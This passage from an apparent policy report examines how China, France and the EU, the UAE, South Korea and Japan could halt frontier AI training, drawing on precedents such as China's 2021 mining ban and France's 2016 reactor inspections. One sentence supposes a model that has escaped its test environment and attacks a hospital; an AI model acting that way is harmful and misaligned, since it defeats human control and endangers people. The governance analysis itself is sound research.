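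The exceptions may reflect the companies' influence. ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson saying that officials had listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. Trivium China, a research firm, had earlier discussed reports of talks between the ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. This supports Cheng and Lim's account, in which the state negotiates with its developers, at least when it has time.

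### The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for switching off computers across a whole country. Miners run specialised machines that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions to the currency's public ledger and receives new coins. In early 2021 China had more of this computing power than any other country, mostly where coal power or hydropower was cheap.

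| Date in 2021 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | Inner Mongolia | Proposed closing all mines by the end of April to meet energy targets |
| 21 May | A financial stability committee of the State Council | Called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading |
| 9 June | Qinghai province and a prefecture in Xinjiang | Ordered mines to close |
| 18 June | Sichuan province | Told power companies to cut off 26 named projects by 20 June |
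| 24 September | The NDRC and ten other bodies | Published national rules banning new mines and phasing out existing ones |

Provinces closed most of the mining industry before there were detailed national rules. They acted on the committee's statement in May, which dealt mainly with financial risk and mentioned mining in a single sentence. Officials treated the statement as proof of what the leadership wanted and used their existing control over electricity to close the mines. The detailed rules came four months after the statement.

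The provinces moved at different speeds. Sichuan sold miners surplus hydropower during its rainy season, and officials there first met to study how closing the mines would affect the power industry. Sichuan issued its order four weeks after the committee's statement, but gave power companies only two days to disconnect the mines. Most of the delay therefore came from provincial officials deciding how seriously to take Beijing.

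The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked the effect by estimating China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining. The estimated share fell from about 75% in September 2019 to 44% in May 2021 and zero in July. It was back at 22% in September and was still 21% in January 2022.

These estimates come from a few mining pools, which are groups of miners that combine their computing and share the rewards. The pools gave the researchers the approximate locations of their members' internet connections. These pools covered only about a third of all mining, and the researchers assumed that the rest was distributed in the same way. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in another country appears to be in that country. The researchers themselves thought that many Chinese miners had never stopped and had hidden their locations during the summer.

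A separate measurement suggests that most machines were switched off. The Bitcoin network's total computing power can be estimated from how often miners solve the puzzle, wherever they are. It fell by about half between mid-May and early July, somewhat more than China's estimated share in May. It would have fallen much less if large numbers of Chinese miners had merely disguised their locations. Still, the figure of zero was too low, and a substantial amount of mining had returned or resurfaced by September.

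A training halt would be easier to maintain than a mining ban in one important respect. Mining income is proportional to the number of machines, so a small hidden mine is still profitable, and covert miners could scatter their machines among factories and farms. But a hundred H100 chips would need about eighty years to complete a 10^26-operation training run, so a covert frontier developer would have to hide thousands of chips together, or at least connect several large sites.

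Other differences make training harder to stop than mining. A mining machine can do nothing else, so any machine in use broke the rules, and cutting the power to a mine harmed only the miner. An AI data centre can also run permitted work, so activity there does not prove a violation, and cutting its power could harm other users. Officials could check the mining ban's effect against a public measure of the whole network's computing power, but no such measure exists for training. Miners who wanted to continue had to ship their machines to Kazakhstan or Texas, which took months, while a developer with a data centre abroad could send its model weights there over a network.

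The government also values AI more than it valued mining. Mining used scarce electricity, helped people move money out of the country and had few defenders in Beijing. AI is central to national economic plans, and a provincial official who closed a large AI data centre because of one ambiguous sentence would take a considerable risk. To halt training, the leadership would have to give much clearer instructions than it did in May 2021.

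### Could Beijing stop quickly, and would it want to?

There is a strong case that the Chinese government could halt the largest training runs inside the country. A few people can make the decision, the CAC already deals with every major developer, and no court is likely to intervene. Once the Standing Committee had decided, the CAC could contact all nine companies the same day, and their engineers could end the runs within hours. The state also controls the electricity supply and could cut it off if a company refused.

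The opposing argument is that the leadership might learn of the danger late, and that someone would have to verify that training had stopped. The cryptocurrency mining ban took about a month to reach some of the most important sites, and perhaps a fifth of the world's mining was still in China half a year later. Beijing could probably end most frontier runs in China within a few days of a clear decision, but it would probably need weeks to be confident that provinces and companies were not protecting other runs.

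China's willingness to halt training is much less certain than its ability to do so, but its officials do talk about the risk of losing control of AI. The commerce ministry's spokesperson justified the export controls partly as a way of keeping AI under human control, and said China wanted to work with other countries on the danger. This is more than diplomatic language, since the CAC's subordinate bodies are writing standards about the same danger.

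But the leadership has mostly favoured development recently. Sheehan recounts that senior leaders had spent two years restraining technology companies when ChatGPT was released. Alarmed by the gap with the United States, they decided to encourage the companies again. Chinese developers still trail American ones, and the government has a reason not to stop alone while it is trying to catch up.

The Cairo Review lists circumstances in which Beijing would tighten its control over developers. One is a serious safety or political incident, such as a model enabling a major cyberattack or stirring up unrest, which could well lead to a halt. Another is evidence that an American company had crossed a dangerous capability threshold while China depended on private firms with other priorities. In that case the government would be more likely to pool the developers' chips for one enormous training run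 than to halt training.

Sheehan expects the most important safety measures in both countries to be domestic ones, not promises between governments. If he is right, the most likely trigger for a Chinese halt is an accident in China that threatens the party's control.

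## France and the European Union: a champion-based system

France has far fewer developers to stop than China. Only one French company, Mistral AI, has trained large general-purpose models that compete internationally, and the government has supported it as a customer, investor and promoter. The government could therefore reach the main developer easily, but it would be stopping a project it has encouraged since 2023. The French government also shares power with the European Union, which makes most of the rules for such models.

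### Mistral and the French state

Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung and two investment funds, PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, led the round. Existing shareholders also took part, including Nvidia, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. Luxembourg bought shares for the first time.

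Mistral has not published the size of each stake, but all the investors in the round together bought only about 14% of the company (€3 billion of €21 billion). As a shareholder, the French state could argue against a training run but probably could not vote it down.

The state matters more as a customer. The armed forces ministry's AI agency signed a first agreement with Mistral in March 2025. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026). Marchandon (2026) reports in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that the agreement also covers public bodies linked to the ministry, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, and that Mistral's software runs on France's own infrastructure. Thierry (2026) reports in *Un véritable changement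 de paradigme* that the forces use the software to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and help run a robotic unit called Pendragon.

Civilian ministries are customers too. Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) describes a partnership in which the state's digital directorate arranged to test Mistral's models in government software until June 2026. NumSpot, a cloud company launched with help from the publicly owned Banque des Territoires, now offers the models to other public bodies (LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026)). Still, Mistral has more than 125 large business customers and operates in 20 countries, so it could probably survive without the French state.

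Mistral trained its early models partly on rented American cloud servers and partly on Leonardo, a publicly funded supercomputer in Italy, but it is now acquiring its own machines. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million, mainly to put 13,800 Nvidia chips in a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. That is enough chips to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. It has also planned a site in Sweden and, with Nvidia, Bpifrance and the Emirati investor MGX, a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, east of Paris. CSET sees these projects as a way to rely less on American cloud companies, although the chips are American. But in July 2026 Mistral made a deal with Microsoft worth several billion dollars over chip capacity in Europe, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft et Mistral renforcent leur partenariat dans l'IA*.

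Moving training to Mistral's own French sites would make a halt easier, because Mistral would be both developer and operator, and French police could enter the buildings. At the Swedish site, French officials could give Mistral orders but could not cut the power.

### Is one champion easier to stop?

A halt in the United States or China has to reach eight or nine companies, and each may fear that another will carry on. Mistral has no French competitor of its size to worry about. France also has smaller developers, including AMI Labs, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and foreign companies could rent French data centres. But one instruction would probably be enough to halt the largest training run by a French company.

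Deciding to give the instruction would be harder. An American president who halted all training would leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google roughly where they stood relative to one another, but a French president would be stopping the country's only serious competitor to all three. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) finds that European developers are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and estimates that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. France, like China, is behind and so has a reason not to stop first.

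*Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) describes how this reluctance can build up. Leaders who see AI as a contest between nations invest in it, often through national champions, and the institutions they create then favour further competition. The theory explains why states build AI industries but does not rule out that a frightened government would reverse course. It fits the French record. In November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for the most general AI models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, also campaigned against strict rules.

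The army's use of Mistral is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because a halt to training would not switch off models already installed on military servers. The army would lose only the next version, and its generals might not object much to a pause of a few months.

A single champion therefore makes a halt quicker to order and carry out, but may slow the decision to call one. One remedy is to give the decision to someone not responsible for the champion's success. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is a possible candidate, though it also has an interest in Mistral through the Scaleup Europe Fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the Commission's own. A private firm, EQT, manages the fund, which puts some distance between the Commission and the investment. EU officials also do not always favour French projects. In October 2026 they declined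 to fund Arcadia, a military command system backed by Mistral and two French defence companies, because they thought it too exclusively French, according to La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026).

### The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that seems equally capable.

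The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the one in California's law, and the difference matters for France. Epoch AI has estimated that training Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, took about 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will reach it. The second condition matters much more for a halt, because developers plan their computing in advance. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission told them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. A developer that followed this advice would give notice around the start of the run, when training could still be halted.

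The duty also covers American developers that intend to sell their models in the EU. The Commission is therefore legally entitled to early notice of some American training runs, an entitlement the US government no longer has. Developers must show in the notice that the threshold applies, but they need not name the data centre where the training takes place.

Other EU rules help a little in locating training sites. Owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy performance every year. That is enough power for only about 300 advanced chips, so the reports should include every site that could train a large model. They will not show who is using the chips, and a training run could start and finish between reports.

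### Article 93

The Commission, not the French government, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has exclusive jurisdiction, which it exercises through its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. The office can demand a developer's documents. It can also evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*.

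The power to stop a model is in Article 93. Where it is "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a developer for three kinds of measure, set out in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*:

- measures to comply with the basic duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation in Articles 53 and 54
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk
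- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

Although the word used is "request", the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. For a company with revenue below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is half a percent of what Mistral raised in September. Google's parent company could face a fine of more than $10 billion.

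The duties on developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted shortly before that later date, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. It did not change Article 93.

Using Article 93 would probably take weeks. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a decision, although the Commission can skip this step in an emergency. A developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but it would stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

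Article 93 is also less effective for models whose weights are public. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. The Commission could make the company remove them from its website, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

### Does the AI Act reach training?

Article 93's wording on restriction, withdrawal and recall supports Perez's reading of it as a power over the market, because a developer can withdraw a model from sale while training the next one.

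To request a pause in training, the Commission would have to rely on other parts of the Act. It could argue that pausing a dangerous run is a way of reducing risk, which it may request under a clause of Article 93 that does not mention the market. Article 55 makes developers of the largest models assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main pre-training run.

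But under Article 2, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. The drastic measures the legislators listed also do not include stopping a training run. A developer could also argue that the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request risk reduction, and that there may be little to evaluate halfway through a run.

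The Commission's argument is plausible for requiring information and safety tests during training, at least when the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. It is much weaker for ordering the developer to stop training, and weaker still if the developer intends to keep the model for its own use or sell it only abroad. The Act would not cover a model trained exclusively for the French armed forces, because it exempts military and national security uses.

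The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further than the law. Signatories promise to proceed with a model's development only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. A signatory that continued a training run after finding the risk unacceptable would break that promise, and the Commission could take this into account when judging whether it had met its legal duties. But the developer makes the initial judgement, so the code would help least when a company and the Commission disagreed about the danger.

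### What Paris could order by itself

Despite the Commission's exclusive role, France can still act for reasons of national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. France has no law on stopping AI training, so the government would have to use general emergency powers.

| Power | Who decides | When | Use against a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local requisition | Prefect, the state's representative in each department | Urgent threat to public order, health or safety | Could take over a data centre or its staff |
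| Defence requisition | Council of Ministers, by decree | Threat to the population or to activities essential to the nation | Same, across the country |
| State of emergency | Council of Ministers for 12 days, then parliament | Imminent danger from serious disorder, or a public calamity | Searches and house arrest, but no clear power over data centres |
| Article 16 of the Constitution | President, after consulting other leaders | Grave threat to the nation while its institutions cannot function normally | Almost any measure |

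Requisition is the most practical of these. Officials normally use it to keep something running, as in October 2022, when they ordered striking workers at a fuel depot in Normandy back to their posts. To halt training, the state would requisition the chips and leave them idle or use them for something else. It would have to pay, as the US government did when it reserved raw silk for itself in 1941. The state could afford a few months' payment at the Bruyères-le-Châtel site.

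Article 16 is the broadest power and the least likely to apply. De Gaulle is the only president to have used it, for five months in 1961 after an attempted military coup in Algiers. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, later held that judges cannot review the decision to invoke it. Article 16 requires that the constitutional authorities be unable to function properly. Alarming test results at Mistral would not stop parliament or the government from functioning, so a president who invoked Article 16 in response would be going well beyond its terms.

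French courts also recognise that the government has an unwritten power to exceed ordinary law in exceptional circumstances. The government used it in May 2024 to block TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, during deadly riots. The block began within a day or two of the worst violence. Civil liberties groups asked the Conseil d'État, which can rule on urgent cases within about 48 hours, to suspend the block, but it declined. The government lifted the block after two weeks.

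In April 2025 the Conseil d'État ruled that the block had been unlawful. The judges accepted that a government may cut off such a service in a grave crisis, but only if no milder measure is immediately available, and only until it can put one in place. The prime minister had imposed a complete block with no end date. As with Germany's 2011 reactor shutdown, the ruling came long after the stop had served its purpose.

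A French order to halt training would have a better chance in court if the government limited it to runs above a stated size, set it to expire after a few weeks, and explained why inspections would not be enough. The government could probably issue such an order within a day, but the ministers who would sign it have spent years promoting Mistral and might not want to.

### The reactor inspections of 2016

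France has stopped a state champion before by leaving the decision to an independent regulator. In 2016 the state owned about 85% of EDF, the electricity company that runs all of France's nuclear reactors. The reactors' regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), was an independent body created by a 2006 law. Its five commissioners served fixed six-year terms, and ministers could not give them instructions.

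The problem began in late 2014, when tests found too much carbon in steel parts for a new reactor at Flamanville. Excess carbon can make steel more likely to break suddenly. ASN told EDF to look for the same fault elsewhere, and EDF found that the steam generators of 18 working reactors might have it. Some of their parts came from a Japanese foundry and others from a French one.

By October 2016, EDF had checked and restarted six of the 18 reactors, and seven more were already offline. EDF (2016) told investors that the other five were still running. ASN gave the company 72 hours to comment on a plan to inspect those five before their next refuelling. EDF agreed on 17 October, and ASN ordered the inspections the next day.

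ASN's *Décision no 2016-DC-0572* (2016) gave EDF three months to carry out the checks on five reactors: Fessenheim 1, Gravelines 4, Civaux 1, and Tricastin 2 and 4. EDF had to shut the reactors down for the checks and could not restart them without ASN's approval. EDF chose the shutdown dates, planning to stop the first reactor on 22 October, four days after the order, and the last two on 23 December, 66 days after it.

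The case is better evidence that a regulator can overrule a champion than that it can act quickly. A developer given three months to comply could finish most training runs before it had to stop.

The regulator's reasoning would be useful for AI. Because EDF had to show that a sudden break was ruled out, ASN could act on doubt without proving that any of the five reactors was dangerous. EDF had argued that the parts it had not yet checked were probably like those it had. ASN replied that many of EDF's assumptions had turned out wrong since 2014, and that the carbon at two other reactors was worse than EDF had predicted. In Germany in 2011, the burden of proof had been on the regulator.

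The order was expensive for EDF, although its accounts do not separate the cost from that of other inspections that year. French nuclear output fell by 7.9% in 2016, mainly because of additional checks, according to EDF's *Revised 2016 targets reached* (2017). The operating profit of its French generation and supply business fell from €6.9 billion to €6.2 billion, partly because of poor market conditions (EDF's *Résultats annuels 2016* (2017)). Based on the planned dates, EDF lost roughly 3.6 terawatt-hours of electricity by shutting down the five reactors, assuming they would otherwise have run at full power. That electricity was worth about €150 million at €42 per megawatt-hour, the regulated price at which EDF sold power to competitors. Market prices were higher that winter, so the true cost was probably higher too.

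The state did not overturn the order, but it helped EDF in other ways. EDF complained that competitors were exploiting the shortage by buying its power at the regulated price and reselling it at a profit. On 7 November the government proposed rules to limit this, an executive said on a call with investors (EDF, 2016). The state also committed €3 billion to a sale of new EDF shares, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF sees record UK output as French drops*, but EDF had announced the sale six months before the order.

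The government did influence the timetable once. On 12 January 2017, the environment ministry's energy director wrote to ASN that a severe cold spell was coming and that keeping Tricastin 2 running would reduce the risk of power cuts. The same day, ASN's *Décision no 2017-DC-0578* (2017) moved that reactor's deadline from 18 January to 3 February. ASN also had technical grounds, because measurements of twenty similar parts had found no carbon above the assumed limit. A developer whose models ran hospitals or military systems could also ask for a delay by citing the risk to those services, although stopping its training would not interrupt them.

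France has no AI equivalent of ASN. Its national institute for AI evaluation and security, set up in 2025, does research and testing but cannot issue orders. To copy the 2016 arrangement, parliament would have to require a licence for large training runs, put the burden of proof on the developer, and give an independent body the right to suspend the licence. That body would also need to set deadlines in hours, which ASN had no reason to do because the steel in question had been in service for years.

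### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates also has a champion, the technology group G42, but no regulator comparable to ASN that could overrule it. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. As head of the company, he could order a training run to end without needing a law, but no Emirati regulator or court would probably stop a run he wanted to continue.

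The US government provides the outside check. In November 2025 its Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. That many chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The department can withhold further licences if G42 breaks the conditions, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. American companies have more direct control over Stargate UAE, the largest planned site there, because OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. If the US government had halted training at home, it could ask those two companies to stop in Abu Dhabi as well, and G42 would have to consider whether objecting would put its next shipment of chips at risk.

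## South Korea and Japan: conglomerate-based systems

In South Korea and Japan, the companies best placed to train a very large model mostly belong to groups that also run telephone networks, make memory chips or sell electricity. AI is a small part of what these groups do. If Mistral stopped training, it would have little new to sell, whereas SK Telecom, a Korean developer, would still have more than 20 million mobile customers. Such a group could stop a training run without endangering its business. But it also has the resources to contest an order to stop, and governments that depend on its exports and jobs tend to treat it leniently.

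### What the groups own

| Group | Models | Data centres and networks | Other businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK (South Korea) | A.X | Mobile network, data centres | Memory chips, energy |
| LG (South Korea) | EXAONE | Mobile network, data centres | Electronics, batteries |
| Samsung (South Korea) | Gauss | Cloud service, data centres | Memory chips, phones, ships |
| Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA X | Data centres | Search, shopping, payments |
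| SoftBank (Japan) | Sarashina | Mobile network, data centres | Arm, a chip designer, and a large stake in OpenAI |
| NTT (Japan) | tsuzumi | Fixed and mobile networks, data centres | IT services |

Each company in a group is legally separate and often has outside shareholders, but the companies in a traditional Korean group, or chaebol, usually follow a chairman from the founding family. By calling the head office, the government could reach both the people training a model and the people running the computers.

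The groups will also own most of the country's best chips. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply South Korea with about 260,000 of them over several years: up to 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor, 60,000 for Naver and 50,000 for the state. If each chip performs 9×10^14 useful operations a second, 50,000 of them could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 26 days. Samsung and Hyundai want theirs mainly for factories, robots and cars, but could also use them for training.

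So a Korean official would have few companies to call, but getting them to obey could be harder. In August 2022, President Yoon Suk Yeol pardoned Lee Jae-yong, the head of Samsung, who had been convicted of bribing a former president. The government said the country needed Lee's help to get through an economic crisis. A government may well listen to a similar economic argument if Samsung asks for an exemption from a halt.

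Shutting down a whole data centre can cause many other services to fail, as happened in South Korea in October 2022. A fire broke out at an SK data centre south of Seoul, and the operator cut power to the building within about two hours so that firefighters could use water. Kakao, which runs the country's most popular messaging app, had about 32,000 servers there and needed more than five days to restore all its services.

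### The Framework Act on AI

South Korea's Framework Act on AI came into force on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials described it as the first national law to set safety duties for frontier AI. That description covers only national laws, since the EU's duties had begun five months earlier.

Article 32 covers AI systems whose total training computation reaches a threshold set by decree. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. To be covered, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote.

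A company with such an AI system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and maintain a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety accidents. The company must send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

As in California's SB 53, all of a model's training counts towards the threshold. But Article 32 does not require advance notice of a run, and the safety duties start only when the total reaches 10^26 FLOP. A run planned for 1.25×10^26 would be four fifths finished by then. The act is also aimed at businesses that provide AI to others, so a company training a model only for its own use could argue that it was exempt.

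Article 40 lets the minister demand documents or send investigators if he suspects a violation. If they confirm it, he can order the company to cease or correct the violation. Perez points out that an order to end a violation is different from an order to halt a running system.

The difference would matter in a dispute over training. A company that had not assessed its model's risks could correct the violation by assessing them. The minister might argue that training without an assessment was itself the violation, and that the company had to pause the run until it had done one. That argument is plausible, but it would not help against a developer that had completed its paperwork and was training a dangerous model anyway.

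Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that the penalties are lower than the EU's. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), enough to rent a 100,000-chip cluster for six minutes at $2 an hour per chip.

The government has also promised a one-year grace period for investigations and fines, according to Park. During that year, investigators will act only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking*. Until at least January 2027, the minister would therefore be unlikely to open an investigation because of bad test results alone.

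The law may become stronger. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from the opposition lawmaker Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. It is unclear whether "manage" would include stopping a model's training.

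In November the president's AI strategy committee decided that ministries should generally amend existing laws before proposing new ones, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026). The committee exempted defence and security, which the Framework Act does not cover and which will get their own law.

### The emergency shutdown power

South Korea has had a more direct power since 2020 under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a general law on digital technology. The head of any central government agency can ask a company to carry out an "emergency shutdown" if necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

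On paper, this is quicker than anything in the EU AI Act, because Article 60 does not require the agency to investigate first or to find that the company has broken a rule. It applies to companies that develop the technology as well as those that use it.

Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency. It is spread across the whole central government, and no institution is dedicated to using it. The science minister can only recommend standards for emergency shutdowns, so developers do not have to build in a way to carry one out. The 2026 act mentions the emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

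This criticism is mostly right. Before asking for a shutdown, an agency would need someone who could judge whether a model was about to hurt people. The health, energy and science ministries might each assume that another was dealing with it. The country's AI Safety Institute, which had the job of drafting the guideline on AI safety, has some of this expertise but cannot request a shutdown itself.

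One advantage of spreading the power is that a determined minister could act without waiting for colleagues. South Korea could also fix much of the problem cheaply by naming one ministry to take the lead, giving it access to the companies' test results, and keeping an official on call with the phone numbers of the half-dozen main developers.

The wording is a bigger obstacle to halting training. A half-trained model would threaten imminent harm to life if it had escaped from its test environment and was attacking a hospital, but probably not if it had only shown in testing that it could do so. In the second case, its developer could claim good cause to refuse.

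### Presidential emergency orders

The president can also act under Article 76 of the Constitution, which allows orders with the force of law during internal turmoil, external threat, natural disaster or grave economic crisis, if urgent measures are necessary and there is no time to wait for the National Assembly to meet. The president must then ask the Assembly to approve the order. If the Assembly refuses, the order lapses, and any laws it changed regain their effect at that moment, according to CYRILLA's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*.

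President Kim Young-sam used Article 76 on 12 August 1993 to ban bank accounts held under false names. He prepared the order in secret and announced it that evening with immediate effect, so that nobody could move money first. The Assembly approved it a week later. A president who wanted to halt training would have a similar reason for secrecy, because a developer with a day's warning could copy its partly trained weights to another country.

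The Assembly can reverse an emergency measure within hours. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law under Article 77 at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The president has to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members request it, as The Asia Business Daily's *What is the Effect of Declaring Martial Law* explains. Soldiers and police tried to keep lawmakers out of the building, but 190 of the 300 members got in and voted unanimously at about 1 a.m. to end martial law. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m.

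Yoon's martial law lasted six hours, and a halt that short would barely delay a developer's training. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, and a criminal court later sentenced him to life in prison. His removal and sentence will probably make his successors wary of emergency powers for years.

The episode also weakens the case for using Article 76. A president would have to argue that there was no time for the Assembly to meet, but in 2024 it met and voted within three hours while soldiers were trying to stop it. The need for secrecy would be a better argument, as it was in 1993.

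The lawmakers who rushed to the Assembly at midnight were resisting an attempt to shut it down, and they probably would not do the same to defend a training run at LG. President Lee Jae-myung's party also has a majority, so he could probably get approval for a well-explained halt. A president facing a hostile Assembly would be in a much weaker position, particularly if the conglomerates were telling its members what the halt would cost.

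### Money, chips and electricity

The South Korean government funds some of the training it might want to stop. In 2025 it launched a competition to build a national foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt. NovAsia, a magazine from Yonsei University in Seoul, reports that the government chose five teams, including ones led by Naver, SK Telecom and LG, and offered them computing power, Korean-language data and money to hire researchers. The government wants one or two models to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best by 2027.

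Officials dropped two of the teams in early 2026, including Naver's, and later added Motif Technologies, a start-up. So they are willing to withdraw support even from a large company, but Naver can keep training without the programme because it has its own data centres and a large order of Nvidia chips. Losing state support would do much more harm to Motif and to Upstage, another start-up in the competition.

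The government lends each team at most roughly a thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would need about three and a half years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP at the speed assumed above. The government could end a start-up's training run in a day by recalling these chips, but any Korean run large enough for a frontier halt to cover would be on a conglomerate's own machines.

A larger shared site, the National AI Computing Center, is planned for Haenam on the south-west coast and is due to have about 15,000 advanced chips by 2028. The government originally wanted a 51% public stake, but it invited bids twice in mid-2025 and received none. It then cut the public stake to less than 30% and dropped a clause that would have let public investors force private ones to buy them out. Only one consortium then bid. It is led by Samsung's IT services company and includes Naver and Kakao.

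This is the clearest recent example of the groups holding out against the state. They waited until the terms improved, without defying an order, and a group might respond the same way to an informal request to stop training. With a minority stake, the government could not count on winning a vote to stop a run at Haenam. It would do better to include a right to suspend large jobs in companies' contracts to use the chips.

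The state has more control over electricity. It owns 51% of the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), directly and through a state bank, and KEPCO owns the grid and sells almost all the power that customers use. Since 2024, anyone planning to draw 10 megawatts or more has generally needed an assessment of the effect on the grid. Ten megawatts is enough for about 6,000 H100s, little more than half the number needed to finish a 10^26-operation training run in nine months. Officials should therefore know about every new Korean site that could complete such a run in that time.

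KEPCO could disconnect such a site quickly, but it has a legal duty to supply its customers unless it has good reason to refuse. A request under Article 60 might count as a good reason. Without such a request, KEPCO's managers would take a considerable legal risk, since minority shareholders could sue them for the company's losses.

The state is becoming a bigger customer too. Since July 2026, public bodies have had to give AI products and services priority consideration in procurement, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The government could bar a developer that defied a halt from public contracts, but the lost sales would take months to have an effect.

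### Japan's AI law

Japan has no equivalent of Article 60. Park writes that its AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on government guidance, cooperation with companies and international norms, and Perez finds that it gives the government no power to halt anything. The act sets up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policies. If someone develops or uses AI improperly and violates people's rights, the government can look into the case and offer guidance and advice.

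Guidance can be powerful in Japan even though it is voluntary. Ministries have long used administrative guidance to steer companies that depend on them for licences, subsidies or price approvals. The Administrative Procedure Act bars officials from punishing a company for declining to follow it, but companies rarely refuse when they will soon need something else from the same ministry.

### The Hamaoka request

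On 6 May 2011, eight weeks after the Fukushima accident, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric Power to stop every reactor at its Hamaoka plant. Government seismologists had estimated an 87% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 in the region within thirty years. When a reporter asked about the legal basis, Kan replied, "I have simply made a request," and said he would try to persuade the company if it refused, according to the transcript from the Prime Minister's Office. The Independent reported that legal experts confirmed he had no authority to stop a power plant.

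Kan decided within a couple of weeks. His nuclear advisers raised concerns in late April, the economy minister visited the plant during the holidays that followed, and Kan made the decision on 6 May in an hour-long meeting with four colleagues, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request*.

Chubu's board met the next day without reaching a decision, then agreed to the request on 9 May (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *Chubu Electric agrees to shut Hamaoka nuke plant*, 2011). The company began shutting down its two working reactors in turn on 13 May, according to CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group. The last one, Hamaoka 5, stopped on 14 May (World Nuclear Association, *Hamaoka 5*; The Japan Times, *Hamaoka nuclear plant successfully closed*, 2011). A third reactor was already off for inspection and stayed off. Chubu therefore took three days to agree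 and another five to stop the reactors. In Germany that March, RWE had shut down Biblis A on the day it received a formal order.

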